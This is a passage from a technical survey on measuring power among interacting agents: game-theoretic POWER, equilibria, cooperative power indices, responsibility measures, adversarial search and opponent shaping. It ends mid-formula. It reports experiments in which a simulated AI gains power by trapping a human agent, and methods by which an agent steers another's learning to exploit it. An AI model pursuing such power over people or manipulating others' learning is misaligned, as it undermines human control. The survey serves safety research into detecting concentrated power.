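Here t is the player's own type, a is its action and σ₋ᵢ is the other players' policies. The function fᵢ is the player's expected reward from that action, given anything its type reveals about the others' types. The maximum is over actions and the average E is over types. The single-agent definition measured POWER at a state. Here the other players' policies take the place of the state, and there is no discounting because there is only one round.

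In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c, and that the total equals c if and only if their policies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares what each player could earn with what it does earn. Write Uᵢ(σ) for player i's actual expected reward. Whatever its type, the player's best action earns at least as much as the action or mixture of actions that its policy selects, because a maximum is never smaller than an average. Averaging over types gives POWER(i, σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ). Adding this up over all the players gives

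Σ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(σ) = c

The last step holds because the rewards always add up to c. No player's POWER can be lower than its actual reward, so the two sums can be equal only if every player's POWER equals its actual reward. That requires each policy to select a best action for every type that can occur, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

The same steps show that any excess over c is the total of what each player could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In matching pennies, c is 0. If both players always show heads, the matcher wins a point, which is the most it can win, so its POWER is 1. The other player loses a point but could win one by showing tails, so its POWER is also 1. The sum is 2, which is what the losing player would gain by switching. If both players choose at random with equal probability, neither can change its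 expected reward of 0, so the sum is 0.

Stavrianos explains the excess as double counting. When one player makes a mistake, the reward it gives up counts toward its own POWER, because it could have played better, and toward the POWER of whoever can profit from the mistake. In a chess game between two beginners, either one could easily beat the other by playing optimally, so both have the power to win although only one will.

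Worst-case measures can err in the opposite direction, by leaving part of the reward unassigned instead of assigning some of it twice. Suppose each player adopts the policy that guarantees it the most, whatever the others do. Each then receives at least its guarantee, and since the rewards add up to c, the guarantees can't add up to more than c. In matching pennies, a player that has to pick one side of the coin can guarantee only −1, so the two guarantees add up to −2, while the rewards add up to 0.

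Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who commented on the result, found it obvious, because if one player in a constant-sum game plays better, the others have less room to get what they want. He did not think that the definition or the theorem added any insight. Turner replied that he had wrongly expected the players' POWER always to add up to the constant, and that at first he did not believe the theorem. He had also considered defining power as the ability to impose one's will against the others' best efforts, but decided that this was not quite right. He was excited that he could prove the intuitive conclusion with the same notion of power as in his single-agent results.

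Shimi became somewhat more enthusiastic after rereading the proof and realizing that POWER describes how well each player could do with everything else held fixed. He also observed that the definition shifts much of the difficulty to working out the other players' policies. Another commenter disliked the implication that everyone has more power when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the constant total. Turner thought this would be misleading, since the sum of the players' power does vary away from equilibrium.

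The theorem matters to anyone who tracks total POWER during training, because a high total may mean only that the agents are making mistakes. Stavrianos also suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them. Whether that happens depends on how they improve. Suppose that in matching pennies the matcher shows each side half the time, while the other player shows heads 60% of the time. The matcher's POWER is 0.2, which it could earn by always showing heads, and the other player's is 0. If the matcher learns to exploit the pattern and always shows heads, it earns more but becomes completely predictable. The other player's POWER then rises to 1, and the total goes from 0.2 to 1.2.

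This can happen because a player's own policy does not appear in the formula for its POWER. In a one-round game, a player can change only the POWER of others. With two players and a constant sum, a player reduces the other's POWER by becoming harder to exploit, but a policy that earns more against the current opponent may be easier to exploit later.

### Several equilibria and joint options

Assuming equilibrium play gives each player a single value in any two-player constant-sum game, because all the equilibria have the same expected rewards. In other games, the expected rewards can differ between equilibria. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. They get 10 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. They are in equilibrium if both choose A, if both choose B, or if each chooses A with probability 1/11. Each agent's POWER is 10, 1 or about 0.91,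 depending on which equilibrium the analyst assumes.

The choice of equilibrium can also determine who appears more powerful. Suppose two identical robots are at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, and the rules favour neither. If one crosses while the other waits, the one that crosses gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both go or both wait, neither gets anything. In one equilibrium, the robot on the left goes first and has a POWER of 2, while the robot on the right has 1. Another equilibrium reverses these numbers, and in a third the robots randomise and each has 2/3.

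If one robot could commit to crossing before the other decided what to do, it could get the outcome it prefers. Turner gives a similar example, in which a driver in a game of chicken tears off the steering wheel so that the other driver has to swerve. He regards this as a form of power, but says the multi-player definition doesn't cover it.

A measure that lets only one agent change its policy at a time also leaves out what agents could gain by changing their policies together. In the game with rewards of 10 or 1, suppose both agents are stuck at B. Each has a POWER of 1, because switching to A alone would give it nothing, but each would get 10 if both switched.

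The example also shows that a conjecture of Stavrianos's needs a condition on which policies the players use. He suspects that if all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of the best each could possibly get. This is true in the example when both agents choose A, which gives a total of 20. When both choose B, the total is 2, even though the agents' interests are perfectly aligned and their policies are in equilibrium.

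The countries in the Treaty of Rome example can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the Netherlands joins Italy in voting for 10 million, while Germany still votes for 1 million and the other three still vote for 5 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes that every country prefers any agreement to none, but this failure to agree is still a Nash equilibrium, because no country can give any sum the 12 votes it needs by switching alone. If only Italy switched to 5 million, that sum would have 11 votes, and if only the Netherlands did, it would have nine. If both switched, it would pass with 13. A measure has to consider coalitions as well as individuals to capture what the two countries can do together.

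### Freezing one agent while the other learns

Instead of choosing among equilibria, researchers can let the agents learn in turn. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) used this approach in *Instrumental convergence* to model a person who shares an environment with a much faster-learning AI. They first found the human agent's best policy for each of many reward functions, while the AI moved at random. They then froze the human agent's policy and trained the AI against it, with a reward function of its own. Finally, they calculated each agent's average return from every combination of positions.

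Harris and simonsdsuo call both averages POWER, but they measure different things. The AI's figure is the best it can do given what the human does. The human's figure is what it earns by keeping a policy that it learned before the AI was competent. In the room with three exits, an agent like this would keep walking to its favourite exit even after a co-player had closed it. If the co-player closed an exit at random, the agent would average 1/2, although it could average 2/3 by adapting. Harris and simonsdsuo justify this by supposing that an AI would learn so fast that the human would seem not to learn at all by comparison. This assumption gives the AI a large built-in advantage.

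The main experiments used a maze of 31 cells, which allows 961 combinations of positions for the two agents. The agents' reward functions were independent, so knowing one gave no information about the other. The researchers compared the agents' POWER at each combination. A negative correlation across combinations means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They ran the comparison with short-sighted and far-sighted agents, and with and without a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell.

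| Discount factor γ | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. Harris and simonsdsuo call this instrumental misalignment by default, because the agents' interests in positions conflict even though their goals are unrelated. In one comparison with short-sighted agents, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it had more options. The AI's POWER rose with its own options but depended very little on where the human stood.

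A calculation helps to explain this pattern. The experimenters drew a separate reward for each combination of positions, so the human's reward for entering a cell depends on where the AI is at the time. Suppose the human can enter either of two cells. If the AI has only one possible move, the human can compare two known rewards and expect 2/3. If the AI has two possible moves and the human can't predict which it will make, the human has to choose the cell with the better average and can expect only about 0.62. The human therefore becomes less certain of its reward as the AI gains options. The AI doesn't face this uncertainty, because it has learned against the human's fixed policy and knows what the human will do.

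Preventing the agents from sharing a cell had different effects depending on how far ahead they looked. It weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents, because standing next to each other now restricted both of them, so both had an interest in keeping apart. In the comparison above, the AI's corridor position was right beside the human. With the AI there, the human's POWER fell to 0.640, below the 0.651 it had with the AI at the junction.

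The same rule made the conflict stronger for far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was much lower in those positions. When the researchers varied the discount factor, they noticed that this advantage appeared quite suddenly somewhere above 0.9. They call this observation anecdotal, but it matches the pump example, in which a short horizon hid the threat.

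The correlations depend heavily on how the experimenters set up the rewards. If each agent cared only about its own position, and the agents could share a cell, neither could affect the other. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, so the correlation across all 961 combinations would be exactly zero. The −0.54 and −0.32 in the table therefore come from the assumption that each agent has random preferences about where the other one is. People often care what others are doing nearby, but this is a strong assumption to build into a test of whether unrelated goals lead to conflict. The corridor result is more convincing because there the AI gains from physically blocking the human.

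The policy the AI follows while the human learns also matters. In the reported experiments, the AI always moved at random during this stage. Harris and simonsdsuo say that this choice affected the results fairly strongly in early tests, and that a human trained against a predictable AI was usually easier to exploit later. They did not study this systematically, and they describe their conclusions as based on examples.

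In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, Harris also varied how similar the agents' goals were. With independent goals, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. This correlation reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, and with identical rewards their POWER was identical. The 0.2 figure depends on how he mixed shared and independent goals, so it is not a general threshold for avoiding conflict.

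### Treating the other agents as noise

The equilibrium that Shah and colleagues use is one between agents that seek only empowerment and count one another's actions as noise. With one action and one quantity to control, the researchers' formula for empowerment reduces to

E = ½ log₂(1 + G/(N + I))

where G is the strength of the agent's effect on its own future, N is the noise in its sensor and I is the interference from other agents. If G is 3 and N is 1, an agent on its own has 1 bit of empowerment. If a co-player's actions add interference of 2, it has half a bit.

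With many actions and many quantities, each agent also has to decide how to vary its actions. The method first approximates the system's equations with linear ones, around the path the system would follow if nobody acted. Each agent can vary its actions only by a limited total amount, and it puts most of that variation where its actions stand out best from the noise. Engineers call this water-filling, because water poured into an uneven basin collects in the lowest parts first. Each agent's choice changes the noise for the others, so the agents take turns recalculating until their choices stop changing.

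At that point, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium. Under certain mathematical conditions there is only one, and the procedure finds it from any starting point. Outside those conditions, a single equilibrium is not guaranteed, so the difficulty with multiple equilibria can return.

Each round of calculation adds up the effects of every agent on every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of agents. Many of these effects may be negligible. In Shah and colleagues' flock, agents in the nearest band of distances influenced each other, on average, more than 700 times as much as those in the next band.

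When the method calculates empowerment, it assumes that co-players vary their actions as widely as suits them. When an agent chooses an action, it instead assumes that everyone else will do nothing for that step, and moves to wherever its own empowerment will then be highest. Because the formula treats co-players as noise, it does not count being able to ask for help as part of an agent's empowerment. A co-player that would open a door on request is a source of power in the ordinary sense, but the formula counts its actions only as interference.

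Shah and colleagues first tested the method on two pendulums with their tips joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could apply torque at its own pendulum's hinge and sensed only that pendulum's angle. The researchers varied each agent's maximum torque and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian of upright. When both agents sought their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to get upright and hold the other down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could be upright at once, though each then usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have. With a maximum torque below about 0.5, neither got upright.

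The researchers then had the agent on the right maximise the empowerment of the agent on the left. The left pendulum reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some where it could not under selfish control. Giving the helper more torque extended that range further. The same selfish objective had produced both domination and sharing, depending on the agents' relative strength, so giving every agent the same objective does not ensure that they will end up with similar power.

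The second test used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed across a surface. In the standard model, each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also gave each agent some control over its turning, which it used to maximise its empowerment over its own heading. They tracked the flock's order parameter, which is 1 when all agents move in the same direction and 0 when their directions cancel out.

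Without the added control, the order parameter approached 1 and average empowerment steadily fell, as each agent lost the ability to move independently. With the control, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment remained much higher. The flock was still highly organised, because the agents had formed two streams moving in opposite directions. Random movement would also give an order parameter near 0, so the researchers had to look at the distribution of headings to see the pattern.

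These agents did not learn. They calculated each move from the known equations of the system, and Shah and colleagues leave training agents with this kind of objective to future work. The simulations show what agents would do if they could compute their empowerment and had no other goal, so they are limited evidence of how trained agents with their own tasks would behave.

In a final variation with 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of a single leader, which maximised its own. The leader's empowerment rose. The followers lined up with one another, giving up their freedom of direction, and the leader moved against them.

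## Dividing power among agents that act together

The rise in the leader's empowerment in that last simulation is easy to measure, but there is no obvious way to divide it among the 99 followers who produced it. The same difficulty arises when only two agents contribute. Suppose B and C supply a part to agent A, which gets a reward of 1 when it receives the part. B and C can each work or fail, and under their usual policies both work. In a redundant system, B and C can each make the whole part, so A gets its reward if either works. On an assembly line, B makes one half and C the other, so A gets its reward only if both work.

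If B fails while C works as usual, A loses 0 in the redundant system and 1 on the line. These losses are B's one-step adversarial power over A in each system, and C's power is the same. If both fail, A loses 1 in either system. The individual powers therefore add up to 0 in the redundant system and 2 on the line, although A can lose at most 1 in each.

The figures would add up correctly if A's reward were a sum of separate parts, such as half a point for B's work and half for C's. Here the effect of B's action depends on what C does, so no part of the reward comes from B alone. For teams of more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the pairwise figures over an agent's co-players and leave the choice of a better rule to future work. The average is 1 on the line, but adding eight agents that don't affect A would lower it to 0.2. In the redundant system the average is 0, even though B and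 C together can destroy the whole reward.

### Averaging over coalitions

Cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together, starts by assigning a value v(S) to every coalition S. Here v(S) is A's reward when the members of S work and everyone else fails.

| Who works | Redundant system | Assembly line |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| C only | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |

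The simplest measure of B's contribution is the value when everyone works minus the value when everyone except B works. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) call this the counterfactual value in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to such indices. It gives the same results here as one-step adversarial power, because both measures change one agent at a time while the others keep working.

The Shapley value takes smaller coalitions into account as well. Imagine that nobody is working at first and that the agents start one at a time in a random order. Each agent gets credit for any rise in A's reward when it starts, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With n agents, this is

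φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The reward is produced by the agent that starts first in the redundant system and by the agent that starts second on the line. B and C are each equally likely to start first or second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both systems.

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight:

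β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

B can join C or start alone. In each system, B makes a difference in one of these two cases, so its Banzhaf value is also 1/2. The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ in larger groups. On a line with three stages, each agent has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

Political scientists use both values to measure voting power, by calculating how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Under the Treaty of Rome, Luxembourg's power was zero on either measure. A coalition needed 12 votes to win and Luxembourg had one, so its vote could only matter if the other members of a coalition had exactly 11. That was impossible because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes.

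The choice between the two depends on which properties the analyst wants. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) lists four that together determine the Shapley value:

- Dummy player: an agent that never changes the value of a coalition gets zero.
- Symmetry: agents that always make the same difference get the same amount.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each agent's amounts are added too.
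- Efficiency: the agents' amounts add up to the value of everyone working together.

The Banzhaf value has all of these except efficiency, and *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) calls it unsuitable for dividing a payoff for that reason. Unlike the Shapley value, it has a property that *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) calls 2-efficiency: if two agents merge, the merged agent's value is the sum of their separate values. If an attacker takes control of two stages of the three-stage line, the combined Banzhaf value of those stages stays at 1/2. Their combined Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which would be strange for a measure meant to track concentration of power.

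The Shapley value is the same for the redundant system and the line because it is symmetric and efficient. In both systems, B and C are interchangeable and the total reward is 1, so any rule with these two properties must give B and C 1/2 each. Such a rule cannot show whether one of two interchangeable agents could destroy the reward alone.

The Banzhaf value fails to distinguish the systems for another reason. B matters on the line only when C works and in the redundant system only when C fails, and the Banzhaf value gives these two cases equal weight. A weighted version replaces the equal weights with a probability p that each other agent works. If p is 0.9, B's value is 0.9 on the line and 0.1 in the redundant system. As p approaches 1, these values approach 1 and 0, which are the results of changing one agent at a time.

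Averaging can also hide an agent's power. Naudot and colleagues describe a three-agent game in which a coalition of one or two agents is worth 1, and the empty and full coalitions are worth 0. The game could represent a narrow workshop where one or two agents can work but three get in each other's way. An agent adds 1 by starting alone, changes nothing by joining one other agent, and subtracts 1 by joining two. These contributions average to 0, so its Banzhaf value is 0 even though it can ruin the work of the other two.

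The same guide covers indices for whole groups. If we treat B and C as a single player, its counterfactual value in both systems is 1, the loss they can cause together. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game. They also describe indices that ignore which agent is which and measure how much the average value changes with each additional member. In the redundant system, the first worker adds 1 and the second adds nothing, while on the line the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. These indices distinguish the two systems, but they would not identify the agent to worry about in a team whose members differ.

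### Counting how many others must change

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how close an agent is to being decisive. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on the agent, the degree is 0. On the line, A's reward already depends on B, so k is 0 and B's degree is 1. In the redundant system, either B or C would matter only if the other failed, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2 for each. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one vote mattered. If the result is 6–5, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

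These degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total, so two agents can both have a degree of 1 when each is a single point of failure. Chockler and Halpern propose using the measure to assess fault tolerance. A degree of 1/3, for example, means the system can survive two simultaneous failures. A designer could require that no agent's degree exceed 1/3.

The degree of responsibility does not depend on how much is at stake, so it would be the same if A's reward were 1,000. It also counts every change equally, even if some agents contribute more than others. Chockler and Halpern discuss two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because the porch would have held if either had stayed away. They suggest weighting each change by its size. This changes nothing when the porch can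 bear 999 pounds, but if it could bear only 50, so that either load alone would break it, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it considers possible. If B thinks it is equally likely to be in the redundant system or on the line, its degree of blame for A's reward is 3/4. Despite the name, the formula applies to any outcome, including good ones.

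### Responsibility after a failure

If B and C both fail, the two systems swap degrees of responsibility when we measure responsibility for A's loss. In the redundant system, either agent could have saved the reward by working, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. On the line, neither could have saved it alone, so each has 1/2. To find single points of failure, one should therefore measure responsibility for a reward while the system is working, because responsibility for a loss would point to the wrong system.

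Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter test. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In one example, structured like the redundant system, two factories can pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. Each factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility. In another example, structured like the line, a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and a governor both support it. Neither can guarantee this alone, so if the prisoner is executed, nobody is responsible, which is a responsibility gap.

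The result is even stranger on the line when B fails and C works. Under this test, B is not responsible, because it could not be sure that C would work. Having the agents act in turn, each seeing what the others have done, helps only if C goes first. If B goes first and fails, C can no longer save the reward and the gap remains.

Closing responsibility gaps can require concentrating power. Jiang and Naumov describe a result by Naumov and Tao about agents that act at the same time, possibly over several steps, with full information. Someone is always responsible for a bad outcome if and only if, on every path the process can take, one agent can at some step settle the outcome either way. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship. Jiang and Naumov point out that the result applies only to this kind of procedure, and that many less trivial procedures have no gaps. But the same tension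 appears in one of their own examples. A dance team of two men and a woman must include a man and a woman in the same colour. If the men choose their costumes first and the woman last, only she is responsible for a mismatch, because she can always match one of them. She is also the only one who can cause a mismatch alone.

Chance can affect responsibility too. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two cars approaching a junction in the snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. Mu and Najib define the value of a coalition as the probability of a crash if its members do what they actually did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. This is 1 for both cars together, 0.6 for the first,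 0.2 for the second and 0.12 for neither. The Shapley value then gives

First car: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The total, 0.88, equals the risk that the cars could have avoided, whereas changing one car at a time would have given 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to more. The car with better brakes bears more responsibility because it could have done more. This method therefore accounts for differences in ability, but it still gives B and C 1/2 each in both systems if both fail.

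### The cost of coordinating

B and C's ability to destroy A's reward together matters less if they have no practical way to coordinate. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) includes the difficulty of coordinating in a measure of blame. Its example is a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish will die if at least ten overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. His choice makes almost no difference, so his individual blame is close to zero, yet the group is clearly to blame.

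Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assign blame to groups first. For each way the group could have coordinated, they multiply the resulting fall in the probability of the outcome by (N − extra cost)/N, where N determines how much the cost matters. The group's blame is the highest result. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members. They justify this with Young's proof that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first situation.

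We can apply this to B and C by treating A's reward as the outcome. Suppose that failing alone costs nothing and that coordinating costs half of N. On the line, B alone, C alone and the pair each have a blame of 1, so B and C get 1/2 each. In the redundant system, only the pair could have stopped the reward, and the cost of coordinating reduces the pair's blame to 1/2, so B and C get 1/4 each. If coordination were free, they would get 1/2 each in both systems. If coordination were impossible, they would still get 1/2 each on the line but nothing in the redundant system.

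An individual's share can rise while the group's total falls. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that its members could have pressured one another to pass. Making this social pressure less effective lowered the group's blame from 0.390 to 0.317, but raised the blame of one member who had voted no from 0.073 to 0.079, because her own vote now mattered more. Similarly, making it harder for agents to coordinate can reduce what they can do as a group and make each one more important.

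The method is demanding because it requires an estimate of the cost of coordination for every group, and it allows each agent only one action. There is also a philosophical objection to dividing blame at all. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. If some group effects are like this, efficiency is the wrong requirement, and it is better to report what the group can do without assigning shares.

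### IMPACT

Stavrianos proposed another approach in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal post that he describes as unreviewed. It represents the game as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. An action's IMPACT is the change in the expected outcome when we learn the action, if we already knew everything it was based on. An action that follows with certainty from what came before therefore has no IMPACT. If a referee tosses a coin and the players all shout the result, only the toss can have IMPACT.

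Suppose B and C each work 90% of the time, independently. On the line, A's expected reward is 0.81. It falls to 0 if we learn that B failed and rises to 0.9 if we learn that B worked. In the redundant system, it starts at 0.99, falls to 0.9 if B failed and rises to 1 if B worked. The variance of these changes is 0.0729 on the line and 0.0009 in the redundant system. Stavrianos proves that the variances for all the variables can't add up to more than the variance of the outcome, which limits the total IMPACT in a system.

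IMPACT therefore distinguishes the two systems, but its value depends on how unpredictable the agents are. If B and C always work, IMPACT is 0 for both in either system. It can also miss joint effects. Stavrianos describes a game in which everyone tosses a fair coin and the group wins if the number of heads is odd. No single toss changes the chance of winning, although the tosses together determine the result. Stavrianos said he suspected that IMPACT was analogous to the Shapley value. Any resemblance is loose, because the Shapley value is still 1/2 for B and C when both are certain to work.

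| Measure | Redundant system: B and C each | Assembly line: B and C each | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial power | 0 | 1 | How much could this agent destroy alone? |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | What is its share of the total? |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | How often would it matter if all coalitions were equally likely? |
| Degree of responsibility for the reward | 1/2 | 1 | How close is it to being decisive? |
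| Share of group blame, if coordination costs half of N | 1/4 | 1/2 | What is its share of what the group could feasibly have changed? |
| IMPACT, as a variance, at 90% reliability | 0.0009 | 0.0729 | How much does its action explain of the variation in the outcome? |

To detect concentrated power, a designer needs both the individual figures from the first row and the loss that each coalition could cause. For B and C as a pair, that loss is 1 in both systems. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a reward or a bill.

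### Credit for a result and power over it

Agents that learn as a team often receive one shared reward, so each needs a way to know whether its own action helped. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and several methods for solving it resemble the measures above. A difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if the agent had taken a default action. A counterfactual baseline replaces the default with an average over the actions the agent's policy might have chosen, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Shapley-based methods average an agent's contribution over coalitions.

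These methods evaluate what an agent did, whereas power depends on what it could have done. Suppose that on the assembly line C always works and B works 90% of the time. When B works, the reward is 1 and the baseline is 0.9, so B gets a credit of 0.1. Its one-step adversarial power is 0.9, because it could reduce A's expected reward from 0.9 to 0. If B becomes completely reliable, its credit falls to 0 and its power rises to 1, the maximum possible on this line.

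Actions that an agent never takes can also affect its power without affecting its credit. If B could wreck the machinery and leave A with a reward of −10, B's power would rise from 1 to 11. The counterfactual baseline would stay the same because B's policy never chooses that action, and so would the difference reward, unless the designer had made wrecking the machinery the default action. A training system therefore can't use the credit it already calculates as a substitute for measuring power.

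The same distinction applies to methods that explain events after they happen. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) trace how one different action would have changed an outcome. In their simulation, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an estimated 82% chance of success. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition.

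To divide an effect between the two agents, the researchers first let only one of them respond to the change while the other repeated its original actions. They did this for 8,728 alternative actions, each of which would have greatly improved the outcome of a failed treatment. The two separate effects did not add up to the joint effect, with a discrepancy of up to 95%. Using the Shapley value instead made the shares add up. As the simulated clinician came to trust the AI more and overrode it less often, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero with complete trust. A clinician who never overrides the AI may still be able to, so a share of zero is not evidence that the clinician has no power.

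A second experiment shows a more serious problem with using these shares to measure power. A language model acted as a planner and instructed two agents that delivered objects in a grid world. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The method assigned all of the effect that passed through the agents' behaviour to the agent that made the delivery, and none to the planner. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that the planner received no share because it cannot directly influence the environment. But an agent that gives orders can have a great deal of power without acting on the environment itself.

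### The cost of searching joint actions

Finding the most damage that a coalition can do requires a search over joint actions. If each agent has six actions and k co-players can deviate for T steps, there are 6ᵏᵀ fixed sequences to try:

| Co-players deviating | Steps | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 46,656 |
| 3 | 5 | about 4.7 × 10¹¹ |

At 1,000 simulations per second, the second search takes 47 seconds and the third takes about 15 years. These times are for one coalition in one starting state, and 20 co-players can form 1,140 groups of three. If the environment is random, the search also has to include plans that respond to what happens.

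If the model of the environment is known and has few enough states, planning takes much less computation than trying every sequence. The search can work backwards from the last step and store the worst result from each state, so it never examines the same situation twice. With 10,000 states, three co-players and five steps, this means checking 10.8 million combinations of state, step and joint action. Large environments have too many states to list, so this method no longer helps. A general shortcut is unlikely. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a decision procedure for responsibility gaps is Π₃-complete, even if every agent acts only once and in a fixed order. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm exists for Π₃-complete problems.

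Random sampling works well for averages. Computing the exact Shapley values of 20 agents requires the values of 2²⁰ coalitions, about a million. If adding an agent to a coalition never lowers its value and raises it by at most 1, 10,000 random orderings of the agents are enough to estimate one agent's Shapley value with a standard error of at most 0.005. Sampling is much less reliable for finding the worst case. If only one of the 46,656 sequences is harmful, 1,000 random attempts have about a 2% chance of finding it. A 90% chance would require about 107,000 attempts, more than twice as many as are needed to check every sequence once.

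A learned adversary, a policy trained to make the co-players reduce A's reward, can search much more efficiently. It learns from partly successful attempts and can find long sequences of actions in environments too large to search exhaustively. Any damage it does proves that such damage is possible, but its best attack gives only a lower bound on the coalition's power, because training may have missed a worse one.

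A learned adversary may miss the joint power in the redundant system, even though it is as great as on the assembly line. A loses nothing when only B or only C fails, so the adversary gets no sign that either failure is useful. If B and C each start by failing at random 1% of the time, they will fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. On the assembly line, each failure reduces the reward immediately, so the adversary will soon find it. Starting some training runs of the redundant system with B already failing would help, because C's failure would then have an immediate effect.

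## Measuring power over an agent that is still learning

The searches described above look for the most damage co-players could do to agent A while A's policy stays fixed. If A is still learning, the result may be out of date after A's next update, and it leaves out any influence the co-players have over what A learns.

Both difficulties come from non-stationarity. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent can influence how its co-players' policies change, because its actions affect what they observe and learn from.

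### One learning step

Suppose agent i's policy depends on adjustable numbers θᵢ, called parameters, and agent j's policy on parameters θⱼ. Write Vᵢ(θᵢ, θⱼ) for i's expected return. A simple learner moves its parameters in the direction that raises its own return fastest:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ + α∇ᵢVᵢ(θᵢ, θⱼ)

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's parameters, and the learning rate α sets the step size. The gradient also depends on agent j's parameters, because what i should change depends on what j is doing. So i's updated policy depends partly on j's current one.

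In matching pennies, for example, suppose i wins if the coins match. If i shows heads with probability p and j with probability q, then i's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and its gradient with respect to p is 2(2q − 1). Let α be 0.1 and let i start at p = 0.5. If j shows heads every time while i gathers experience, i moves to p = 0.7, and if j shows tails every time, i moves to p = 0.3.

At p = 0.5, i's expected reward is 0 whatever j does, so j's one-step adversarial power over i is zero. But j can show heads until i has moved to p = 0.7 and then switch to tails, which gives i an expected reward of −0.4. Showing tails also moves i back to p = 0.5 at the next update, so j can repeat the cycle, averaging 0.2 per round. At equilibrium, each player's expected reward is 0.

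How quickly a measurement of POWER goes out of date depends on the learning rate, α. In the same example, agent j's POWER, the most it could earn against i's current policy, rises from 0 to 0.4 with the first update. It can change by at most 4α per update in this game, so with a learning rate of 0.001 it would take at least 25 updates to change by 0.1, and a designer could safely measure less often. There is no such simple limit for a neural network, because a small change in its parameters can sometimes produce a large change in behaviour.

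### Shaping the next update

Opponent shaping means acting to steer how another agent learns, as well as affecting its present reward. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method, called LOLA. An agent using LOLA chooses its policy according to the return it expects after its co-player's next update.

In the notation above, j maximises Vⱼ(θᵢ′, θⱼ) instead of Vⱼ(θᵢ, θⱼ). If the update is small, a first-order approximation gives

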